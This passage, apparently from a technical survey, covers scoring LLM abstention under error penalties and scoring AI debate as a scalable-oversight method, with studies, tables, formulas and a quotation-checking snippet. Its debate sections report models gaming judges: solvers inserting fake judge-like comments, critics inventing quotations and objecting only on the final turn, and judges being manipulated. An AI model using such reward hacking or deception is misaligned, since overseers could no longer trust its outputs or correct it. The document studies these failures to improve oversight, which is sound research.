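| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raises every model's score under the stated rules but lowers it under ordinary accuracy, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would reject it. The small gains in the second column come from a different procedure, in which abstaining was not allowed and the check picked the better of the two answers.

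Stating the rule also raised all four models' net scores at t = 0.5 without the check, and with one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained too little at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, where all four had negative net scores without the check and would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Few public benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks featured on four influential leaderboards as of June 2025, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench gave even a little credit for admitting uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, "I don't know" may get a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6. SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but developers often quote only the accuracy score.

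One exception is Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a net score with +1 for correct and −1 for wrong answers, corresponding to t = 0.5. Another is *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), which compares three commercial products that search a collection of documents before answering. It gives +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −4 for wrong answers, corresponding to t = 0.8. Google's product had the highest accuracy (96.8%, against 94.8% for OpenAI's and 86.6% for CustomGPT.ai's), but OpenAI's had the highest score with the penalty for errors. The documents did not contain the answer to 18 of the 1,000 questions, and for these the researchers counted any reply other than an abstention as wrong, even if it was true. Google's product answered these questions 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%. The researchers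 work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came third on the penalised score.

### Whether models follow the stated threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be following the rule's threshold or just reacting to the mention of abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) distinguishes these explanations. To follow a threshold, a model must have abstention available as a reply, apply the threshold to its probability of being correct, and have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

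The main experiments used four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, which makes 12 versions. Moon gave them short factual questions with the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Half of the prompts also had a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The mean abstention rates on 500 questions were:

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
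|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although under the rule a higher threshold should increase abstention. Permitting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55% abstention.

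The model already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, so its rate had little room to rise. But four other models, which abstained on 38 to 66% of questions with the line, increased their rate by at most 3.4 points. Constant abstention could also be rational for a model that gives almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Such a model would be badly underconfident here, because with a calibrated threshold it could have answered 46% of the same questions at t = 0.5 and been right on 71% of those.

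The models' decisions on individual questions are harder to justify. Without the "I abstain" line, the models declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40.1% for one version. Such a reversal can't be justified if the model's estimate of its chance of being correct stays fixed, though Moon notes that the stated threshold might change the estimate, and some reversals may be noise.

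To test the second requirement alone, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it. If the stated probability is 80%, a model that follows the rule submits the answer when t is 0.5 and abstains when t is 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Their average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained no actual question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when shown its own answers, yet its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. Evidently, a model that can compare two stated numbers won't necessarily do so when answering a question.

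Results for the third requirement, that the models decline the right questions, were inconclusive because they depended on the grader and on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts.

At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored lower with only the rule than they would have by always abstaining. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study did respond to the threshold, so Moon's result may not hold for the largest models. But a high abstention rate alone does not show compliance, whatever the model's size. An evaluator should test several thresholds, and if the prompt for one includes a line naming the abstention reply, the prompts for the others should too.

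### Payoffs, instructions and confidence

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that states the payoffs +1, −1 and +0.4, asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the model also gives its best guess, which shows whether it would have got the question wrong.

With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and 64.5% of its answers were correct. When asked plainly, it answered 97% of the questions, and 46.7% of those answers were correct. The improvement is large, but 64.5% is still below the 70% threshold that the announced payoffs imply. Under those payoffs, the model earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining.

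Removing the request for a confidence number reduced coverage to 25%. With a simpler prompt that just permitted "I don't know", coverage was 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. The last two columns give the share of would-be errors on which the model abstained, and the share of correct answers that it submitted:

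| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Errors withheld | Correct answers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | above 1 | 77.6% | 67.7% |

A hundredfold penalty for errors had almost no effect. A reward of 40 for abstaining had a clear effect. With that reward, a model that maximised its points would never answer, yet GPT-5 mini still submitted two thirds of its correct answers. These results fit Moon's if, as Moon suggests, whether the prompt rewards abstaining matters much more than the size of the reward.

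*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, so abstaining was always the right reply. It scored replies +4, −1 or 0. On questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly in every earlier run, it chose a wrong option 12.8% of the time. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5 or 2 made little difference (13.1% and 13.2%). The instructions had a larger effect, as they did when models could stop on impossible coding tasks. Without the explicit instruction to abstain if no option was valid, GPT-5-mini's rate was 23.5%. The same instruction reduced Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31.2% to 9.1%.

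### Applying the threshold outside the model

Since models follow a stated threshold poorly, a developer can have the model always answer and let a separate program decide which answers to submit. The program needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. To get one common estimate, called P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". This raw probability is usually too high, so the developer collects some graded answers and fits a curve that converts it into a realistic one. The program submits the answer only if the converted probability exceeds the threshold t.

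A stricter threshold can then never increase coverage. In Moon's experiments, coverage with the external threshold was 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at t = 0.75 and 4% at t = 0.9, compared with 7 to 9% at every threshold for prompts with the "I abstain" line. On the abstention-reward scale, the external threshold scored 0.067 higher at t = 0.5, with no clear difference at t = 0.75. At t = 0.9, it scored 0.006 higher on that scale and 0.063 higher on the penalty scale, so comparing published differences requires knowing which scale they use.

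The curve has to be fitted on questions similar to the ones it will be used for. Moon fitted one on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At t = 0.75, it submitted 29% of the answers and scored below always abstaining. In a separate test with one model at the same threshold, a curve fitted on 100 graded answers also scored below always abstaining, while 200 were enough for a small gain. A developer who moves to a new kind of question should therefore grade a few hundred answers and fit the curve again.

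### Training a model to abstain

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used Qwen3-14B to compare an external threshold with two kinds of training. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or reply "IDK", with rewards of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK". The second left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy, called a selector, on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. The table averages scores on the reduced-stakes scale at t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, neither of which was used in reinforcement learning.

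| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | Errors among TriviaQA answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | −0.14 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning, four variants | −0.03 to +0.01 | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.08 to −0.02 |
| Calibrated P(True) | +0.02 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.03 |
| Calibrated selector | +0.04 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.01 |
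| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than P(True) and made fewer errors. The 99% interval for its advantage excludes zero. Most of the added coverage came at t = 0.85, where P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers. But the selector was trained and calibrated on TriviaQA. No method beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, a different question set.

The grader used exact matching, so it had the false fails described in the previous section. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. Correcting these labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

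The four reinforcement learning variants differed in how many replies the training program compared at once, how many thresholds it used for each question, and whether the reward changed with the threshold. None of these choices made a reliable difference over three runs each. The training algorithm partly explains why the threshold had so little effect. An answer earns c − t, where c is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If every reply in a group is an answer, subtracting the group's mean reward gives

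$$(c_i - t) - (\bar{c} - t) = c_i - \bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the share of correct answers in the group. The threshold disappears, so the model can learn the cost of an error only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

Penalizing errors at all had a much clearer effect. In earlier experiments by the same team, which used other questions and training settings, Qwen3-14B scored 0.17 higher on TriviaQA after training with the threshold reward than after training with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. Two models with 1.7 billion parameters improved by 0.13 and 0.34.

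Training can also push a model to abstain on every question. Suppose t is 0.75 and a model is right 40% of the time but can't tell which answers are right. Answering then earns −0.35 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training makes abstention more likely on every question. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the model learns nothing from that group, just as when every reply fails. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning collapsed into always abstaining. A developer who sees the average reward settle at exactly 0 should check coverage before concluding that training has converged.

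Moon instead trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of answering or declining at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, with the choice based on the model's recalibrated P(True). The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. On 300 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it abstained every time at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. On the main questions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised its coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to over 93%.

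A version trained on four thresholds did better. Its coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at t = 0.5 and 5% at t = 0.75, but it still stopped abstaining when asked to be brief. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who trained a separate model for each penalty and outperformed an external threshold when penalties were high. Training one model to adjust to any stated threshold seems harder.

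### Scoring stated confidence

A grader can also ask the model for an answer and a probability that the answer is correct, and score the probability. The usual measure is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - c_i)^2,$$

where N is the number of questions, $q_i$ is the stated probability for question i, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that states 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, the expected contribution is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability.

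The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a program submits each answer whenever q exceeds t, and a grader scores it on the reduced-stakes scale at every threshold from 0 to 1. The average score for one question is

$$\int_0^{q}(c-t)\,dt = cq - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{c-(q-c)^2}{2}.$$

Over a whole test, this equals half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. An evaluator who collects a probability for every answer can therefore compute the net score at any threshold without rerunning the model.

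The formula also shows why the Brier score should be read alongside accuracy. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right on 5% and always states 5% has a score of 0.0475, which looks much better even though the model is right far less often. Half the difference between accuracy and Brier score is 0.18 for the first model and about 0.001 for the second. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which Humanity's Last Exam reports. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

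In Terven and colleagues' experiments, calibration improved the Brier score of P(True) on TriviaQA from 0.314 to 0.189, and the calibrated selector reached 0.154. On NQ-Open, the selector's Brier score was 0.172, better than the 0.237 of calibrated P(True), but its net score stayed below zero at both tested thresholds. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, so a better one doesn't guarantee a good result at the threshold a developer cares about.

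Models often state confidences that are too high to be useful. In eight of Moon's 12 model versions, at least 93% of stated confidences were 90% or higher, although all 12 were right on only 35 to 61% of questions when they had to answer. Stated confidences like these need the same recalibration as P(True) before a program can compare them with a threshold.

### Recognising an abstention

All of these scores depend on the grader telling abstentions from wrong answers. Confusing the two doesn't affect plain accuracy, because both get 0. At t = 0.75, however, each abstention graded as a wrong answer lowers the score by 3 points. If the grader marked four of system B's 40 abstentions wrong in the example above, B's net score would fall from 20 to 8.

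The simplest abstention detector is a phrase rule. Moon's rule searches the first sentence of a reply for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure", "unable to answer" or "unknown". It misses abstentions such as "There are no reliable records of her birthplace", and it wrongly flags the answer "The Tomb of the Unknown Soldier". It also counts hedged answers such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was Lyon" as abstentions.

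Moon compared this rule with two model graders. On a random sample of 240 replies, people and a separate model labelled each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention without seeing the graders' verdicts, and then settled their disagreements. The graders matched these labels as follows:

| Grader | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 97.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% |
| Phrase rule with answer matching | 83.8% |

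These percentages cover the whole grade, so some of the rule's errors come from answer matching. On abstentions alone, in a larger set of about 3,300 replies, the rule agreed with Qwen3-30B 93.8% of the time, and the two model graders agreed with each other 97.5% of the time.

The choice of abstention detector can change a result considerably. Qwen3-30B and the phrase rule gave different results on whether OLMo 3 7B had abstained in 207 of 1,000 replies at t = 0.75. OLMo's net score per question was −0.23 with Qwen3-30B's verdicts and −0.54 with a scoring method that used the phrase rule. Most of that difference came from how the two methods counted abstentions.

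Model graders can also fail. Do Rosario and colleagues used a small model to separate attempts from abstentions. In a trial run, they found that the model had been failing without an error message, and that the backup procedure would have scored every abstention as wrong. Including a few known abstentions in each run and checking that the grader gives them 0 would expose such a fault.

Abstentions are easier to detect if the model must use a fixed reply. Terven and colleagues accepted only "IDK", and their review of 24 abstentions confirmed all of them. But Moon's results show that naming the reply can greatly increase abstention, so this method is better suited to comparing systems that all get the same instruction than to measuring how often a model abstains in ordinary use.

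The grader also needs a fixed rule for hedged answers. Suppose it first searches for the correct answer anywhere in the reply and checks for an abstention phrase only if it finds none. The reply "I don't know, but perhaps Lyon" then scores 1 if Lyon is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model can guess on every question without risk. To prevent this, the prompt can require the final answer in a marked field, and the grader can count any reply with an answer in that field as an attempt, even if the surrounding text expresses doubt.

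## Scoring debates

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a debater who lies will lose, because the opponent can find the flaw and explain it to the judge.

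Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know but the judge may not. The grader compares the judge's verdict with the stored answer, as it would for any short answer, and doesn't need to read the arguments.

### What a program can check

| Check | What the program does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | compares the judge's choice with the known answer | the judge chose correctly for a bad reason |
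| Quotations | searches the source text for each quoted passage | an accurate quotation misleads out of context |
| Turns and length | counts turns and words | a short argument is still a bluff |
| Order | shows the judge the same arguments in another order | the judge makes the same error both times |
| Sides | has each debater defend each answer | a debater wins equally often with true and false answers |

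Quotation checks matter most when the judge can't see the source. A simple version ignores capital letters and line breaks:

```python
import re

def verified(quotation, source, min_words=4):
    def clean(text):
        return " ".join(text.lower().split())
    q = clean(quotation)
    pattern = r"(?<!\w)" + re.escape(q) + r"(?!\w)"
    return len(q.split()) >= min_words and bool(re.search(pattern, clean(source)))
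```

The pattern requires the match to start and end at a word boundary. Otherwise "he had sold the boat" would match inside "she had sold the boat". But if the story contains the sentence "Mara never said that she had sold the boat to Ellis", the quotation "she had sold the boat to Ellis" passes the check and misleads the judge by leaving out "Mara never said that". Showing the judge the whole sentence around each quotation would prevent this particular trick.

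The same check can compare quotations with what the opponent wrote. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to argue against them as a critic. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge often believed them. A search of the transcript would have exposed the invented quotations.

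Length limits affect who wins. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50 to 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to the excess.

The order of the arguments also affects the verdict. A judge who always picks the first argument gets 100% if the true answer always comes first, but 50% if each debate appears in both orders. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore made two versions of each of their 100 debates, one in each order. They also had both debaters write each turn at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. A grader should report how many verdicts change after the swap, since the average score doesn't show this.

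None of these checks can show that an argument is sound. A debater can quote accurately, keep to the limit and win in both orders even if the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

### Win rate, judge accuracy and agent score difference

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the debater's answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) averages the win rate over both assignments of sides, because some answers are easier to defend. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer.

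A debater's win rate can differ widely from the judge's accuracy. Suppose debaters X and Y debate 100 questions twice, swapping sides in between. X wins 80 debates when it defends the true answer and 70 when it defends the false one, so its win rate is 75%. The judge picked the true answer in the 80 debates that X won with it and the 30 that Y won with it. That is 110 of 200, or 55%, barely better than guessing. Win rate measures persuasiveness, so a developer who selects debaters by win rate alone may end up with ones that are better at defending false answers.

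*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is also the wrong measure if the aim is to reward honesty. It considers a hypothetical judge who believes whatever a model chooses to argue. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without checking anything. If the model started to lie, the judge would reward it just as much.

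They also object to the baselines. Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Beating consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than often hearing just the wrong one. A comparison with an unaided judge is also hard to interpret when the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't, because debate then gives the judge more information.

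They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

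| Situation | $p_\top$ | $p_\bot$ | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with an attentive judge | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| One advocate and a trusting judge | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| A judge who believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A judge who finds the lie more convincing | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |

The trusting judge gives a truthful model more credit than the attentive judge does (0.90 against 0.70), but it gives a lying model almost as much credit as a truthful one. A negative value means that a model earns more credit by lying than by telling the truth.

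When two copies of the same model write their turns simultaneously, switching sides leaves the transcript unchanged, so $p_\bot = 1 - p_\top$ and ASD is just another way of expressing the judge's confidence in the truth. For consultancy and other one-sided arrangements, ASD provides different information from judge accuracy.

The logarithmic version becomes infinite if any $p_\bot$ is 0, so the experiments used a version based on the Brier score from the previous section. This version simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$ and has a maximum of 2. Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the debaters were three stronger models from 2024, two of which were tested both with and without a calculator.

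| Arrangement | What the judge hears | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| No help | nothing | 1.235 |
| One-sided argument | one argument for one answer | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | one advocate, whom the judge can question | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | both sides | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate scored highest, but only slightly higher than no help. The score equals $4p_\top - 2$ when $p_\bot = 1 - p_\top$, so the average probability on the true answer was about 0.81 without help and 0.85 to 0.86 after simultaneous debates. Consultancy scored much lower than no help, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the advocate made this judge easier to manipulate. The number of turns made no significant difference.

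ASD depends on models that argue for a false answer when told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue more convincingly. ASD is also an average, so it can look good even when the judge fails badly on a few questions. Sudhir and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

### When debate helps the judge

The experiments that made consultancy the standard baseline used reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave both debaters a story and a question with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the transcript but not the story. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments of this kind, says the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the story, so the judge had some facts to rely on. Model judges picked the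 right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had only the question. Across 23 debater configurations, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges.

Part of this gain came from debaters passing on evidence that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper led by Kenton, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

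Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what makes debate succeed or fail. In their debates, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge, which sees the whole problem, labels the solution correct or incorrect. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer with no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

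The judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score combines precision (the fraction of the judge's uses of the label that are right) with recall (the fraction of the label's true cases that the judge finds). If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never finds a wrong solution.

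| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, judges' acceptance of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection of correct ones hardly changed. These were the pairs in which the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. A developer can measure both conditions on a sample before running debates. However, five pairs are too few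 to establish a rule, and the successful ones were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later rewrite by the same researchers, describes the condition as a minimum capability for the judge.

Judge accuracy is also hard to interpret if the judge already had an opinion. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after a debate on obscure scientific topics, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but stayed about the same after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above chance. When other judges answered a related question after the debate, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper calls this a transferable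 benefit, but its reported p-value of 1.0 gives no support for that.

Model judges had mixed results in the same study. When no belief was induced, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't significant at the 5% level. Measuring accuracy only after the debate would have missed that fall, because 79% looks respectable on its own.

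### Training debaters with reinforcement learning

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first training method for debaters that made judges more accurate. It used the hidden-story task and assigned each debater a side. In two more recent experiments, a single model learned to be both the solver, which writes solutions, and the critic, which argues against them. The most important result in those experiments is whether the solutions improve, because a deployed model would usually answer without a debate.

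Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r. The rewards did not depend on known answers, which were used only to measure accuracy.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
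|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Match with the known answer | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. The solver had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own remarks, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy differed by only about two points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one, so the slower decline is the more important result.

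The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for doing so and did not become honest. Late in training, it rarely conceded and often objected to the wording of the problem.

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports worse behaviour from a critic with a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In four-turn debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended between the levels reached by training with the judge alone and by training on known answers. This may be because better solutions still won somewhat more often than worse ones, which is enough when replies are compared within a group.

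The two experiments differ in their models, problems and limits on critiques, and Wells and colleagues report a single run per arrangement. In both experiments, the solver's accuracy alone would not have shown the critic's tricks. A score for debate training should therefore also include how often the judge accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects correct ones.

If answers are known during training, the grader can reward the critic for the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried paying the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, but it learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were noisy or hard to change. *MADA-RL* (2026) avoids the judge altogether. Its critic reads several models' answers and gives its own, and the correctness part of its training signal is

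$$2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G),$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is its own correctness and $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of the other answers that are right. If $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, the critic gets 1.5 for being right when only a quarter of the others are, and 0.5 when three quarters are. This discourages it from simply copying the majority, although it doesn't test whether its criticism would convince anyone.

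### Debate at an equal budget

A debate produces several replies to each question, and sampling one model several times often improves results too. The simplest alternative to debate is majority voting, in which the same model answers repeatedly and the most common answer wins. *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet* (2024), by Jie Huang and others, which Kenton and colleagues cite, tested a kind of debate in which several models discuss a question and settle on an answer without a judge. This debate improved on a single reply but was no better at reasoning than majority voting with the same number of responses.

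Methods that produce the same number of responses can use different numbers of tokens. Debaters also read each other's arguments, so a debate could use more compute even when the response counts match. The next section covers how to count this compute.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) comes closer to testing judged debate at an equal token budget. The researchers sampled many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a weaker model score them as the judge, and studied the effect of selecting more strongly for high scores. On programming problems, stronger selection by the judge alone lowered accuracy, while adding a critic and then a rebuttal raised it. The control had no critic, but its solver could think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined.

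Debate kept its advantage on the programming problems and on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but longer thinking worked better on formal proofs in the Lean language. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, chosen because the model often failed them. The control used the same number of thinking tokens as debate, not a majority vote over repeated samples. So debate can add something that extra thinking doesn't, but the experiments don't show whether it would beat repeated sampling with the same total compute.

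Much of the compute used for debates may be unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, selecting the critique that most lowered the solution's score was no better than using an ordinary critique, within the margin of error. Rebuttals did help on two of the three tasks in those experiments, and Kenton and colleagues found that they helped when the judge was weak, so they are worth testing before a developer drops them.

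### Committees of generated programs

If a program could judge the arguments themselves, scoring debates would take little compute and people could inspect the judge's reasoning. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) tested a similar approach on pairs of ordinary replies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 Python programs, guided by ten criteria such as logical coherence. Each program scores both replies and votes for the higher-scoring one, or abstains if the difference is small. The researchers kept the programs that did best on 500 labelled examples, which left fewer than twenty programs per dataset, and used a statistical model to weight their votes.

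On five sets of human or model preferences, the committee agreed with the label 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. It was as accurate as a 13-billion-parameter model judge and 47 times as fast. When the committee passed its uncertain cases to a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement rose to 82.2%, and the process was about twice as fast as using that judge for every pair.

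The researchers also changed details that shouldn't affect the verdict. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, with nine openly available models as the comparison:

| Change | Program committee | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two replies | 0% | 40–94% |
| Richer formatting | 23.1% | 2–20% |
| Unsupported citations added | 20.3% | 2–27% |

Each program scores one reply at a time, so the order of the replies can't affect its score. But the committee was more sensitive to formatting than any of the nine models. A coding agent then edited the programs to remove such biases, which reduced the changes to 13.7% for formatting and 17.3% for citations. The reply with richer formatting still won slightly more often after the edit (53.3%, up from 48.9%).

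These results don't support using such a committee as the judge of a debate. The labels record which reply someone preferred, and that reply may not be the true one. One example program measures coherence partly by comparing the words in different parts of a reply, so a well-organised false argument would score well on that measure. Trained debaters are also likely to find such weaknesses, since the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to use bold type and capital letters. The programs are better suited to checking quotations and limits while a judge assesses the argument.

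### The need for known answers

Judge accuracy and agent score difference require a known true answer. Win rate and checks on quotations, length and order don't, but a debate can pass all of these checks and still end with the wrong verdict. This limits what the scores can establish, because debate is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably themselves. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who had the answers would train on them directly.

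Researchers measure a judge's accuracy on questions with known answers and assume that it will do about as well on others. This assumption is weakest for questions about values and open research problems, where debate would be most useful. There may be no calculation or quotation to settle a disputed step in these debates, so a persuasive falsehood is harder to expose than in mathematics.

The gap in ability between debaters and judges may also be larger in practice than in the tests. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models separately as debaters and as judges. On one set of factual questions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters, which is encouraging. But they estimate that oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points ahead on a general rating scale, and less often with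 stronger systems. A 400-point lead on that scale corresponds to winning about ten games out of eleven.

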